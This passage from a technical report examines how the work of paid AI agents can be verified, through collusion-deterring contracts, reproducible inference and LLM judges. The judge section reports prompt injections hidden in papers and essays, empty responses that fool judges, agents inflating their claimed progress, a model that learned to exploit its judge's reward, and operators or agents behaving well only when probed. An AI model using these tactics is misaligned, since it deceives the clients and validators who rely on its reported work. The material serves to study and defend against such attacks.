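5. The Colluder's Contract sees that the follower kept its word, so it returns the follower's deposit and pays the $2 bribe.
6. The Traitor's Contract returns the $25 and pays the follower $65.

After its $6 of computing costs, the follower has made $21.

| Follower's profit if the leader lies | Tells the truth | Lies | Lies and reports |
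|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Contract only | $19 | $10 | – |
| With the Colluder's Contract | −$41 | $12 | – |
| With the Traitor's Contract available | −$41 | $12 | $21 |

The leader loses $42. Since it can foresee this, it never proposes the plot, and both providers do the work. A false report costs the informer $25, so it has no reason to invent a plot. Dong and colleagues prove that honesty is the only equilibrium of the full game, and they ran the contracts on Ethereum, where each cost less than $1 at 2017 prices. *Earn While You Reveal* (2023) reused the Traitor's Contract in a protocol that pays people for letting others find the entries their data sets have in common.

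The proof depends on demanding assumptions. The two providers must be separate businesses that each maximise their own profit, so the proof does not cover an agent that owns its validator. The client must be honest. The task must have one reproducible answer that is hard to guess and that a trusted referee can compute, which excludes most code audits. The proof also covers only a single job, but two firms that work together every week may value their partnership more than one reward. Finally, the proof assumes that no outsider pays the providers. Dong and colleagues suggest raising the deposits above any outside bribe, but a client rarely knows how much a false answer is worth to somebody else.

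Colluders could also undermine the Traitor's Contract with a side contract that ties a group deposit, like Chung and Liu-Zhang's, to the referee's verdict. Dong and colleagues argue that no new side contract could defeat the Traitor's Contract, because once the referee steps in, a provider's payoff depends only on whether that provider cheated. But suppose the colluders agree that both lose their $60 deposits, and the follower its bribe, whenever the referee convicts either of them. The informer in the example would then lose $41 instead of gaining $21, so silence would again be the better choice. The client could offer a larger reward, but the colluders could respond with larger deposits. The Traitor's Contract is therefore strongest against colluders who cannot afford to lock up much money.

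### Limiting what a false record can earn

*AgentValve* limits how much money honest clients can have at risk with dishonest agents at any one time, without trying to find out which ratings or identities are false.

The system is a network of trust measured in money. If the company trusts an agent with up to $100, and that agent trusts an auditor with up to $40, the company can pay the auditor up to $40 along this route. A payment can combine several routes. A smart contract reserves the trust that each payment uses, so two payments can't rely on the same $40. If the company is satisfied, the contract releases the reservation and adds direct trust equal to the payment. If the company complains, the reserved trust is permanently lost.

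Suppose honest agents extend two lines of trust, of $10 each, to a group of Sybil identities. The group can create thousands of members that praise, pay and validate one another, but every payment from an honest client must cross one of those two lines, so at most $20 is at risk at once. A newcomer can buy its first $40 of trust from one of a few designated honest participants for a nonrefundable $40 fee.

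In tests with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, the exposure of honest clients stayed at the limit. Under two simple reputation rules, one counting good ratings and the other the value of past dealings, exposure grew in proportion to the number of identities. The limit is proven, so the tests mainly confirm that the software implements it correctly. They also show that the protection blocks many payments in a thin market. On a network of 1,055 participants derived from Ethereum payments, 44% of sampled payments had too little trust behind them to be admitted under any settings, and the most permissive settings reported admitted only half. A simulated network with 8,192 participants and many more connections admitted every payment. Admitting a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21.

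The cap applies only at any given moment, so losses can add up over time. An agent can do honest work to gain trust and then cheat on a larger order. A malicious client can also tie up other people's trust by repeatedly leaving its payments unresolved until the deadline.

For services like the code audit, undetected bad work is the larger problem. If a client gives no feedback by the deadline, the contract releases the trust as though nothing had gone wrong, and the agent can cheat again. A client that approves a careless audit does more harm, because its approval raises the amount it can next entrust to the same auditor.

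## Tests of whether AI work can be re-executed

Several of the schemes described so far penalise a party when a second run of the same job gives a different result. That is fair only if two honest runs match, and with language models they often don't. An operator can make them match by controlling the software, the hardware and how its server groups requests, but this usually makes the runs slower.

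### Why the same request gives different text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token it knows, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token. A validator can also keep the randomness but reuse the agent's seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. Either approach should reproduce the text exactly, but both can fail because the scores vary slightly between runs.

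The variation comes from rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals. In a language model the differences are usually tiny. But if two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice.

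Re-running the same request on the same model can give a different result, and Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause is batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. GPUs, the chips that run most large models, split up long sums differently depending on that number. An agent's request might share the server with five other customers' requests and the validator's re-run with 50, and neither party can normally see or control this. A common explanation is that GPUs do many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this is not the main cause. When it multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical every time.

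Hardware and software can also change the result. Two GPU models may do the same calculation in a different order, and so may two programs on the same GPU. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two programs can each be perfectly repeatable and still produce different results. A validator therefore needs more than the agent's prompt and seed.

### How often honest runs differ

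Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000-token answers included 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. A validator that re-ran this prompt and required identical text would therefore fail an honest agent more than 92% of the time.

All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a mismatch doesn't show that either answer is wrong.

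Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found the same pattern with a smaller Llama model. They ran 350 requests for 512-token answers, first one at a time and then on a busy server. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched completely. After the first difference, the texts quickly diverged. Short answers are therefore much easier to re-execute than long reports.

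Models that reason at length before answering seem to be less repeatable. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises tests by Yuan and colleagues on mathematics competition problems, using 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Even without random sampling, reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens. Accuracy varied by up to 9% and output length by up to 9,000 tokens, so the set-up can affect whether an answer is right as well as its wording.

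### What it costs to remove the variation

One remedy is to write GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such programs, all 1,000 answers about Feynman in Thinking Machines Lab's test were identical. In a separate test on one GPU, a smaller Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the standard software and 55 seconds with the repeatable version. An improvement cut the 55 seconds to 42. The lab had made no great effort to optimise the repeatable version.

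SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, has since adopted the same approach. Gond and colleagues found that it processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second as a result. A single customer who needs a repeatable answer can also slow down everyone else. Eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second, but output fell to 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer, because all 11 then had to use the slower programs. *CoRun* (2026) reports that individual matrix multiplications can take up to 36 times as long, and proposes padding every batch to a fixed size instead.

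Gond and colleagues' system first generates text at normal speed. It then replays short stretches in batches of a fixed size and rewrites any that differ. More than half of the requests needed no rewriting, and in the worst test the system recomputed 11% of the tokens. Only requests that need repeatable answers require this extra work, so the method adds the least computation when such requests are rare. A registry that samples jobs after delivery would benefit less, because it might pick any job, so every job has to be repeatable.

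### Exact repetition on fixed hardware

*EigenAI*, the service that Alves and colleagues describe, requires every job to be repeatable. The client's request specifies the software package, the type of GPU, the driver version, the rules for choosing tokens and the seed. The operator runs the job and publishes the encrypted request and output, with a signed receipt that contains a hash of each. For a limited time, anyone can ask for a light audit or file a full challenge, which a committee decides by the two-thirds vote described earlier. Each committee member decrypts the data inside trusted hardware, re-runs the job and votes on whether the output matches byte for byte.

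Alves and colleagues tested the system on two machines with Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Across 10,000 runs drawn from 1,000 prompts, every output and its underlying scores matched. Raising or lowering the batch size by 20% made no difference, nor did running other work on the same GPUs. But between an H100 and an older A100, none of the outputs matched, although the scores differed by only about 0.0000001. A committee using a different GPU model from the operator's would therefore wrongly find every honest operator at fault. Faulty memory also caused mismatches during development until the team turned on error correction.

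Finding no mismatches in 10,000 runs is strong evidence of reproducibility under the conditions tested. If the runs were independent, the true mismatch rate would be below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. But a busy server's batches can vary by far more than 20%, and two machines are a small sample.

Alves and colleagues report that making a model's output repeatable adds 1.8% to its running time. They measured this with batches of eight, against Nvidia's standard mathematics library, so the result doesn't show how the system would compare with a server such as SGLang at full load. The developers ran all of these tests themselves.

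### Comparison within a tolerance

Validators that can't match the operator's hardware can allow for small differences in the results. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. For each token, the model's last layer produces thousands of numbers. Once every 32 tokens, the operator records the 128 largest and packs them into 258 bytes. The validator then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares its numbers with the operator's. The validator can process all the tokens at once, so a check is much faster than the original job. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which used the method to check work from untrusted computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster.

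The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. In a test with 2,000 requests, the exponent (the part of a stored number that gives its rough size) was unchanged in 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096. With the usual 16-bit numbers, a fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

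Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no misses in tests on three models. They chose the thresholds after analysing the errors that honest runs produced, which makes the lack of false alarms less impressive. The thresholds could do worse on a model or GPU the researchers had not examined.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) argue in *DiFR* that using one threshold for all models misses small changes, such as storing a model's numbers with fewer digits to save money. When they fitted the threshold to each model in their own tests, TOPLOC's fingerprints revealed such changes.

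Their second objection, which is harder to fix, is that a fingerprint shows that the right model processed a text but not that the model wrote it. A lazy auditor could type "no flaws found", run the right model over that sentence and submit a valid fingerprint.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the choice of each token. The operator and the validator share a seed, so they add the same random numbers to the model's scores before picking the highest-scoring token. The validator feeds the delivered text into the model and works out which token it would have chosen at each point. If its choice differs from the delivered token, it measures the difference between the two scores. Rounding should cause only occasional, small differences, while a different model causes more or larger ones.

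More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The validator has to check tokens one at a time, because even at 98% a 300-token answer would match in full only about 0.2% of the time. It also has to pool the evidence from many tokens. The table shows roughly how many tokens it needed to separate honest from altered output almost perfectly, with false alarms limited to 1%. The second column is for the token check, and the third is for a fingerprint that Karvonen and colleagues designed as a smaller alternative to TOPLOC's.

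| What the operator changed | Tokens needed, token check | Tokens needed, fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Stored the model in 4-bit numbers | 300 | 2 |
| Stored its working memory in 8-bit numbers | 1,000 to 5,000 | 4 to 20 |
| Raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | Up to a few thousand | Cannot detect it |

These results are for favourable conditions. When a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters ran on A100 GPUs and the validator used newer H200s, the basic token check could no longer reliably detect the change in temperature. Another legitimate program for running the same model differed from the reference by about as much as the 8-bit change did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. An error rate is therefore meaningful only after someone has decided which set-ups are acceptable.

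A check that pools 5,000 tokens may cover several jobs. It can show that an operator has been using the wrong model, but not which client received the bad work.

Operators that don't share seeds are harder to check. A validator can still test whether the text is statistically typical of the model, but a dishonest operator can defeat a simple version of this test by adjusting the temperature. The validator can also request answers at temperature 0, which requires no seed. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an operator could then run the proper model only for temperature-0 requests, much as an agent might work carefully only on jobs it recognises as probes.

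### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Tolerance helps when two honest runs differ slightly. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, instead make honest runs identical across different GPUs and settle disputes without repeating the whole job. A client gives the same job to at least two providers. If their answers differ, a referee looks for the first point at which the calculations diverged:

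1. Each provider sends hashes of its intermediate results, and the referee finds the first stretch where the hashes differ.
2. The providers re-run that stretch and send more closely spaced hashes, until only one step of the job remains.
3. They send hashes for every operation within that step, such as a single matrix multiplication.
4. The referee repeats the first operation on which they disagree and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

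The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. The protocol also works for training, where a job may have thousands of steps. If the providers save 20 intermediate results at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the job during a dispute.

The client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest. If they all give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, and if their wrong answers differ, the referee still accepts one of them.

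Honest providers also have to use software that fixes the order of additions, because otherwise the referee could rule against one just because its GPU added the numbers in a different order. Arun and colleagues' software adds less than 30% to the time for large matrix multiplications and about 60% for a Llama model with one billion parameters. A client who has two providers run the Llama model therefore pays for about 3.2 times as much computing as a single ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs take far more, at least 10,000 times as much computing as the job itself.

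AgentChain's dispute procedure follows the same principle on a blockchain. Dividing the disputed stretch into eight parts each round instead of two cuts the number of rounds for 4 billion steps from 32 to 11. This saves time when each round has to wait for a blockchain transaction, but each round needs more hashes. The developers say in the thread by De Rossi and colleagues that they have connected the procedure to ERC-8004 on a test network and submitted a trial request. This shows that the contracts can open a dispute, but not that two honest agents would produce the same 4 billion steps.

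### Re-running a whole agent

These experiments test the output of a model, but an agent may call a model dozens of times and act on each answer. If it makes 30 calls and each has a 95% chance of giving the same result when repeated, the whole run would match only about 21% of the time. A single different answer can also lead the agent to open a different file or use a different tool, after which the two runs have little in common.

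Repeating the run later would also resend any payment a tool made the first time. The methods of Karvonen and colleagues can't check a closed model, because they require a copy of the model.

The same open model may behave differently from one supplier to another. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. At some of them, the model's tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version. The measure was crude, but tool use is the behaviour that matters most in an agent. An owner could pay for the right model in good faith and still fail a re-run at another supplier.

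If the agent logs every tool response, a validator can replay the log instead of using the tools again. The validator then sees the same web pages the agent saw, and no payment is sent twice. The validator can also check each model call separately, giving the model the recorded history up to that point, so that one difference doesn't affect later comparisons. *EigenAI* partly supports this by letting a request include a hash that covers the documents and tool outputs the model received.

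The hash shows that nobody changed the log later, but the log may have been false from the start. An auditor could skip a scanning tool and record that it found nothing, and every model call would still replay correctly. The validator can catch this by running the scanner itself. To check a web page that has since changed, it would need a signature from the website, a record made by trusted hardware or an independent archived copy. Alves and colleagues list signed logs of calls to outside services as future work, so *EigenAI* as they describe it can verify an agent's model calls but not everything the agent did.

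A log also records only what the original agent accessed, so if the re-run needs a file that the agent never opened, the log won't contain it. A snapshot, which is a copy of the files, databases and software from just before the job, solves this and lets the validator repeat actions such as deletions without harm. The client should take the snapshot, because an agent could leave out files that reveal its mistakes. Some things can't go into a snapshot, such as market prices or the replies of other people and agents.

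Validators can avoid much of this by re-running less. If the agent used a model to write a script and the script did the work, they can run the script again without the model. In the thread by De Rossi and colleagues, the developers of AgentBond, a deposit and escrow service on a test network, describe a related arrangement in which three reviewers see the client's request, the agent's script and its output side by side, and two of them have to agree.

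Validators can also ignore how the agent worked and test only the final product. Two agents may write the same program in different ways, and both should pass if their programs give the right outputs on the same test inputs. For an audit, the validator can try to exploit each reported flaw on a copy of the client's program. A successful attack proves that the flaw is real, whether or not another run of the agent would find it. But these tests don't show whether the agent missed other flaws.

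### How to read a mismatch or a match

When few jobs are bad, even a low rate of false mismatches makes a failed check weak evidence of cheating. At the 1% limit that Karvonen and colleagues used, 1,000 checks of honest work produce ten wrongful failures on average. If instead ten of the 1,000 jobs are bad and the check catches them all, about 20 jobs will fail, and about half of those will be honest work.

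If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly failing honest work, an honest agent has a 63% chance of at least one failure on its record after 100 independent checks. If each failure costs the agent a $500 deposit, it loses an average of $5 per check. That loss might be acceptable on a $100 audit, but not on a model call that costs a fraction of a cent.

A validator can repeat a failed check before reporting it. If the errors are random, two wrongful failures in a row happen once in 10,000 checks. If the mismatch comes from a different GPU, it will return on a repeat, so the second check should use the operator's type of hardware. Validators could also raise the threshold for failure, but they would then miss more small changes or have to examine more text.

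A match shows that the operator ran the stated job faithfully, but the result may still be wrong. If a model misses a flaw, it will miss it again in an exact re-run, no matter how many validators repeat the check, as with the poor scanning tool in the earlier example.

Removing the variation between runs also hides how unreliable a single run can be. If an auditor runs the same model with ten different seeds and only three runs find a serious flaw, the company learns that one run is not enough. It would not learn this from ten exact re-runs, because they would all agree. Validators who want to know whether an audit is any good should therefore vary the seed or use a different model. Honest reports will then differ, and somebody has to judge which findings are right.

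## Experiments on language models as judges of agents' work

An LLM judge can assess questions that re-running the work can't settle, such as which findings in several honest audits are real. In tests from 2026, judges agreed with people on 76% to 97% of jobs about whether the agent had succeeded, depending on the model, the kind of work and the evidence the judge received. That level of agreement can be enough to make carelessness unprofitable on average, but it rarely justifies taking an agent's deposit after a single verdict.

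### From finished work to a recorded score

A judge needs the task, a rubric (the list of criteria) and evidence of what the agent did. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test environment for agents that use software tools, gives its judge the agent's log, the conditions for completing the task and a list of the agent's changes to a database. The researchers compared the judge with three experts, who received the same material so that any disagreement would come from judgement and not from missing information.

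The validator then has to convert the judge's answer into a number for the registry. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested one judge that rates each job from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or more as success. On ERC-8004's scale, a rating of 4 could be recorded as 100 (a pass), 80 (four-fifths of the top mark) or 75 (three-quarters of the way from 1 to 5). Raising the cut-off to 5 would catch more bad work but also fail more good work. A relying party can therefore interpret the number only if the validator's linked report gives the model, version, prompt, rubric and cut-off.

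### Grading the result or the whole log

A judge can look at the finished product alone or at the log of everything the agent did to produce it. An agent might deliver a good audit after uploading the company's unreleased program to a public website, and only the log would reveal the upload. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer. Its judge goes through the log and decides which subgoal each step served, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point and whether the step made progress. The paper contrasts this method with tests that check only the machine's final state.

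Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on the work of agents that operate a phone. Nine graduate students labelled 931 logs as successes or failures, and the researchers tried six judging methods with five models. A method that showed the judge only the last screen was right 76% to 84% of the time. A simple method that showed it 48 screenshots from across the log was right 85% to 91% of the time. The prompts also differed, so the extra screenshots may not explain the whole gap. But when OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was the judge, its worst failures most often occurred because it relied on the last screen and overlooked something the agent had completed earlier.

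More evidence doesn't always make a judge more accurate. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 blurry ones. Long logs also create new kinds of error. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists three: preferring the longer of two logs, overlooking a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and overlooking wrong values that an agent passed to a real tool.

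### How often judges are right

Two judges with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they accept bad work or reject good work. Wang and colleagues examined the logs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such logs, and the agent had succeeded in 30 of them. With the open model Qwen2.5-VL, there were 78, and the agent had failed in 71 of them. The Qwen judges often accepted half-finished work or ignored a condition in the task, such as finding the *nearest* car park. A validator that replaced one model with the other could therefore change an agent's scores even if the agent's work stayed the same.

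Before they discussed the difficult cases, the students agreed with each other on 88.4% of labels, which is about as often as the best judges matched the final labels.

Older judges did worse on web tasks. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 logs of agents using websites. The most precise of their 12 LLM judges, which ran on GPT-4o, wrongly rejected 17% of the successful jobs, and 30% of the jobs it accepted had failed.

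For programming work, executable tests can replace expert opinion as the standard. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) collected patches (changes to a program's code) that 35 coding agents had written to fix 250 real software problems. Hidden tests had already shown which patches worked. Li asked four models (including GPT-6 Sol) from three providers to judge the patches, but left one out of the main analysis because an outage had affected it. The other three judges' median false-alarm rates were 9.6%, 13.1% and 22.2%.

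The judges missed more bad patches when the agents were more capable, perhaps because better agents make subtler mistakes. In a follow-up with eight versions of another coding agent, the rank correlation between an agent's capability and the judges' miss rate was 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. A registry validator that measures its judge's errors on last year's agents may therefore underestimate how much bad work from this year's agents it will pass. Li also tried to correct the scores of new agent versions using the judge's error rates on the old ones, but the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

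Li's results come from a single-author preprint, and the hidden tests can be wrong. An independent human review of the patches was still pending.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined why eight models passed faulty code. In 37% of the cases, the judge overlooked a bug, such as a missing check that the task description explicitly asked for. In another 32%, it lacked information about which parts of the surrounding program the code needed to use. Showing the judge more of the program could prevent the second kind of mistake but not the first, which takes an auditor's skill to avoid.

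Choosing between several attempts is also hard. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge chose one of three patches, each written by a different model, for each of 500 problems. Picking at random would have solved 76.1% of the problems, and always picking the best patch would have solved 84.4%. The judge's choices solved 78.2%, about a quarter of the possible improvement.

Judges do best when the rubric divides the task into small points that can be checked directly against the evidence. In a sample of 100 logs, *iPrefBench* (2026) found that its judge and human annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether phone agents had completed their tasks. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge grading notes for each subgoal, and the judge's agreement with a human rater, corrected for chance, was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Both teams were testing their own judges,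 and the second counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Still, the results suggest that a validator using a judge on an audit would do much better to ask whether the report covers every file in the order than whether it missed anything.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When bad work is rare, a judge's flag is even weaker evidence than a failed re-run, because judges raise more false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 jobs are bad, and a judge catches 80% of the bad work and wrongly flags 10% of the good work. The judge flags 40 bad jobs and 95 good ones, so only about 30% of the flagged jobs are bad. If every flag triggered slashing, about 70% of the penalties would fall on agents that had done nothing wrong.

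The assumed false-alarm rate of 10% is close to the lowest of the three rates Li measured. At the highest, 22.2%, only 16% of the flagged jobs would be bad. For nine flags in ten to be right, the judge would have to flag fewer than one good job in 200.

In one extreme case, Lù and colleagues asked a GPT-4o mini judge whether agents had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended effects. Only about 7% of the judge's flags were right, whatever evidence it received.

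A test set with plenty of bad work can hide this problem. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports that a judge correctly flagged 72 unacceptable patches and wrongly flagged 11 acceptable ones, so 87% of its flags were right. That percentage would have been lower, at the same error rates, if a smaller share of the patches had been bad.

A relying party learns more from a pass than from a flag. In the example, the judge passes 865 jobs, ten of which are bad, so the share of bad work falls from 5% before the check to 1.2% among the jobs that pass.

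The same judge can also deter carelessness. Let d be the share of bad work it catches and w the share of good work it wrongly flags. With S, g and p as in the earlier inequality for spot checks, the condition becomes

S > g(1 − pd)/[p(d − w)]

If the validator samples 5% of jobs after delivery, the penalty has to exceed about 27g. For the $100 auditor, that is about $820, compared with $570 for a perfect check. An auditor that always worked carefully would still lose an average of about $4 of its $60 profit per job to wrongful penalties.

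A validator can avoid most of this injustice by treating a flag as a reason to review the job again. In the example, a human expert would have to review 135 jobs instead of 1,000. If the expert made no mistakes, no honest agent would lose its deposit, but the ten bad jobs that the judge passed would still go undetected.

### Work written to influence the judge

These error rates apply only if agents don't try to mislead the judge. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection by placing a sentence asking for a positive review in 898 papers submitted to AI conferences. Human readers couldn't see the sentence, but software that extracts text from documents could read it. Twelve models then reviewed the papers with and without it. Among papers that had scored below 8 out of 10 without the sentence, the injection worked on 9.5% when GPT-5.4 was the reviewer. With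 the older GPT-4o-mini, it worked on 96.4% of such papers from one conference and 25.8% from another.

In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a command to award top marks, planted in an essay, added an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points. The grading prompt had no protection against such commands, and the researchers suggest telling the model to ignore commands inside the essay. A validator could also compare the text its software extracts with what a person sees on the page, which would expose hidden sentences but not commands in plain view.

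Some judges give credit for no work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response that contained no solution, such as a punctuation mark or only an opening phrase. On average across ten such responses and five sets of questions, GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, OpenAI's o1 6.0%, Claude 4 12.4% and the open model LLaMA3-70B 80.6%. The researchers noticed the flaw while using a judge to train another model, which had stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases that the judge kept rewarding.

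These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current judges. The tests of defences are still useful because some obvious defences failed. Asking a small Qwen judge to reason first and taking a majority of five answers raised its acceptance of empty responses to school mathematics problems from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question, so that the judge only compared the response with the correct answer, cut a larger Qwen judge's acceptance rate on those problems from 87.6% to zero, but on general reasoning questions the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks, traces one weakness to judges that solve the question themselves when they should be assessing the response.

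Retraining the judge worked best. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty openings, labelled as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The two resulting judges accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of the empty responses and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. A validator can also screen out blank or nearly blank work before it reaches a judge, but it would need a different defence against padded reports that look complete.

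An agent can also mislead a judge by describing its work too favourably. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) took 800 logs of agents using websites and rewrote the agents' stated reasoning, leaving their actions and the screenshots unchanged. When the new text claimed progress that the agent hadn't made, the share of failed jobs that judges passed rose by 20 to 30 percentage points with GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. A more confident tone without false claims raised it by 5 to 10 points. The researchers then warned the judge in its prompt not to trust the agent's account. The table shows how much the false claims raised the share of failed jobs that passed.

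| Judge | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |

A rubric of key requirements also helped some judges, though less consistently, and the more resistant judges often failed more of the successful jobs.

Withholding the agent's commentary from judges is simpler and may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Wang and colleagues gave judges three screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.7 points and did not improve Qwen's. Ordinary commentary may also be fairly harmless. In a randomised test of coding agents, Li found no evidence that showing judges the agent's own closing message made them pass more bad patches. The danger is greater when an agent's owner has a reason to make that message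 persuasive.

A judge may also favour work from its own model family. Li cites earlier studies in which models preferred their own output or text they found statistically predictable. Wang and colleagues note that research on judges' biases has mostly examined text such as chat answers and code, so the size of this bias is less certain for agents' actions. The risk is greatest when an agent's owner chooses the validator, because the owner can pick one whose judge uses the same model as the agent.

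### How much a panel adds

If one judge is unreliable, a validator could ask several and follow the majority. If three judges each err on 10% of jobs, the majority errs on 2.8%, as calculated earlier, but only if their errors are independent. If all three err on the same jobs, the majority also errs on 10%, and the second and third judges add nothing. Errors can coincide even if validators don't collude, because the models may have learned from similar data.

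In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same pairs. On 300 pairs from a second data set, the majority vote was right less often than the average judge, 68% of the time compared with 71%.

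To see what a correlation of 0.56 does to the three judges with 10% error, suppose they all give the same verdict 56% of the time and decide independently otherwise. The majority is then wrong in

0.56 × 10% + 0.44 × 2.8% = 6.8%

of cases. The vote removes about a third of the errors, whereas independent judges would remove almost three-quarters.

Researchers often express this loss as a number of effective votes, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three models in Hossain and colleagues' test amount to 1.4 votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges amounted to about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise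 the total above 2.6.

Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. All nine gave a wrong answer on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. These items included many on which people disagree, so they were harder to judge than a routine check.

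Repeating the same model with different prompts adds even less. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product descriptions for online shops. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat each of its members, so a low number of effective votes doesn't make a panel useless. Hossain and colleagues likewise warn that this number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

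None of these three experiments used agents' work, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the same problem arises when models judge it. Of the 48 logs that most GPT-5-mini judges got wrong, 22 were also among the 78 that most Qwen judges got wrong. If the errors were unrelated, the overlap would have been about four.

A validator can reduce the correlation between judges' errors by choosing models that differ more from each other than the leading companies' models do. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models made many more mistakes, and a mixed panel of 11 judged 91.5% of the 400 pairs correctly, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. The researchers recommend measuring each judge's accuracy and the overlap in their errors on a small set of jobs with trusted answers before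 choosing a voting rule. A registry would still need someone to supply those answers, as in Gao and colleagues' analysis of validators' pay.

Panels can also help against manipulation if they combine different models. The survey of attacks reports that panels of seven different models cut attackers' success rates to as low as 10% to 19%, though the results are from older models.

How much a second judge reduces wrongful penalties depends on whether its false alarms fall on the same jobs as the first's. In the earlier example, suppose a second judge with the same error rates reviews the 135 flagged jobs. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, it confirms 32 of the 40 bad jobs and nine or ten of the 95 good ones, so about 77% of the jobs that both judges flag are bad. If it makes the same mistakes as the first judge, it confirms all 135 and the share stays at 30%.

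### GenLayer's panel of validators

GenLayer, a blockchain project, builds such a panel into how its network reaches agreement. Every validator runs an AI model, and GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* says that some use GPT while others may use LLaMA or Claude. The validators' models supply answers that a smart contract needs but a fixed program can't provide, such as what a clause in an agreement means.

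GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism* describes a system that randomly selects five validators for each transaction, or more if a project asks for them. One becomes the leader, carries out the task and proposes a result. The others check it, and a dispute can go to appeal. According to GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle*, the contract's developer decides what counts as agreement. If honest validators can all produce identical results, the contract requires an exact match. Otherwise the developer writes a rule for deciding whether the leader's result is acceptable.

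For a code audit, the contract could require validators to check whether the report covers every file in the order. Validators may word their answers differently and still agree. A loose rule would let a poor result through even if every validator applied it honestly.

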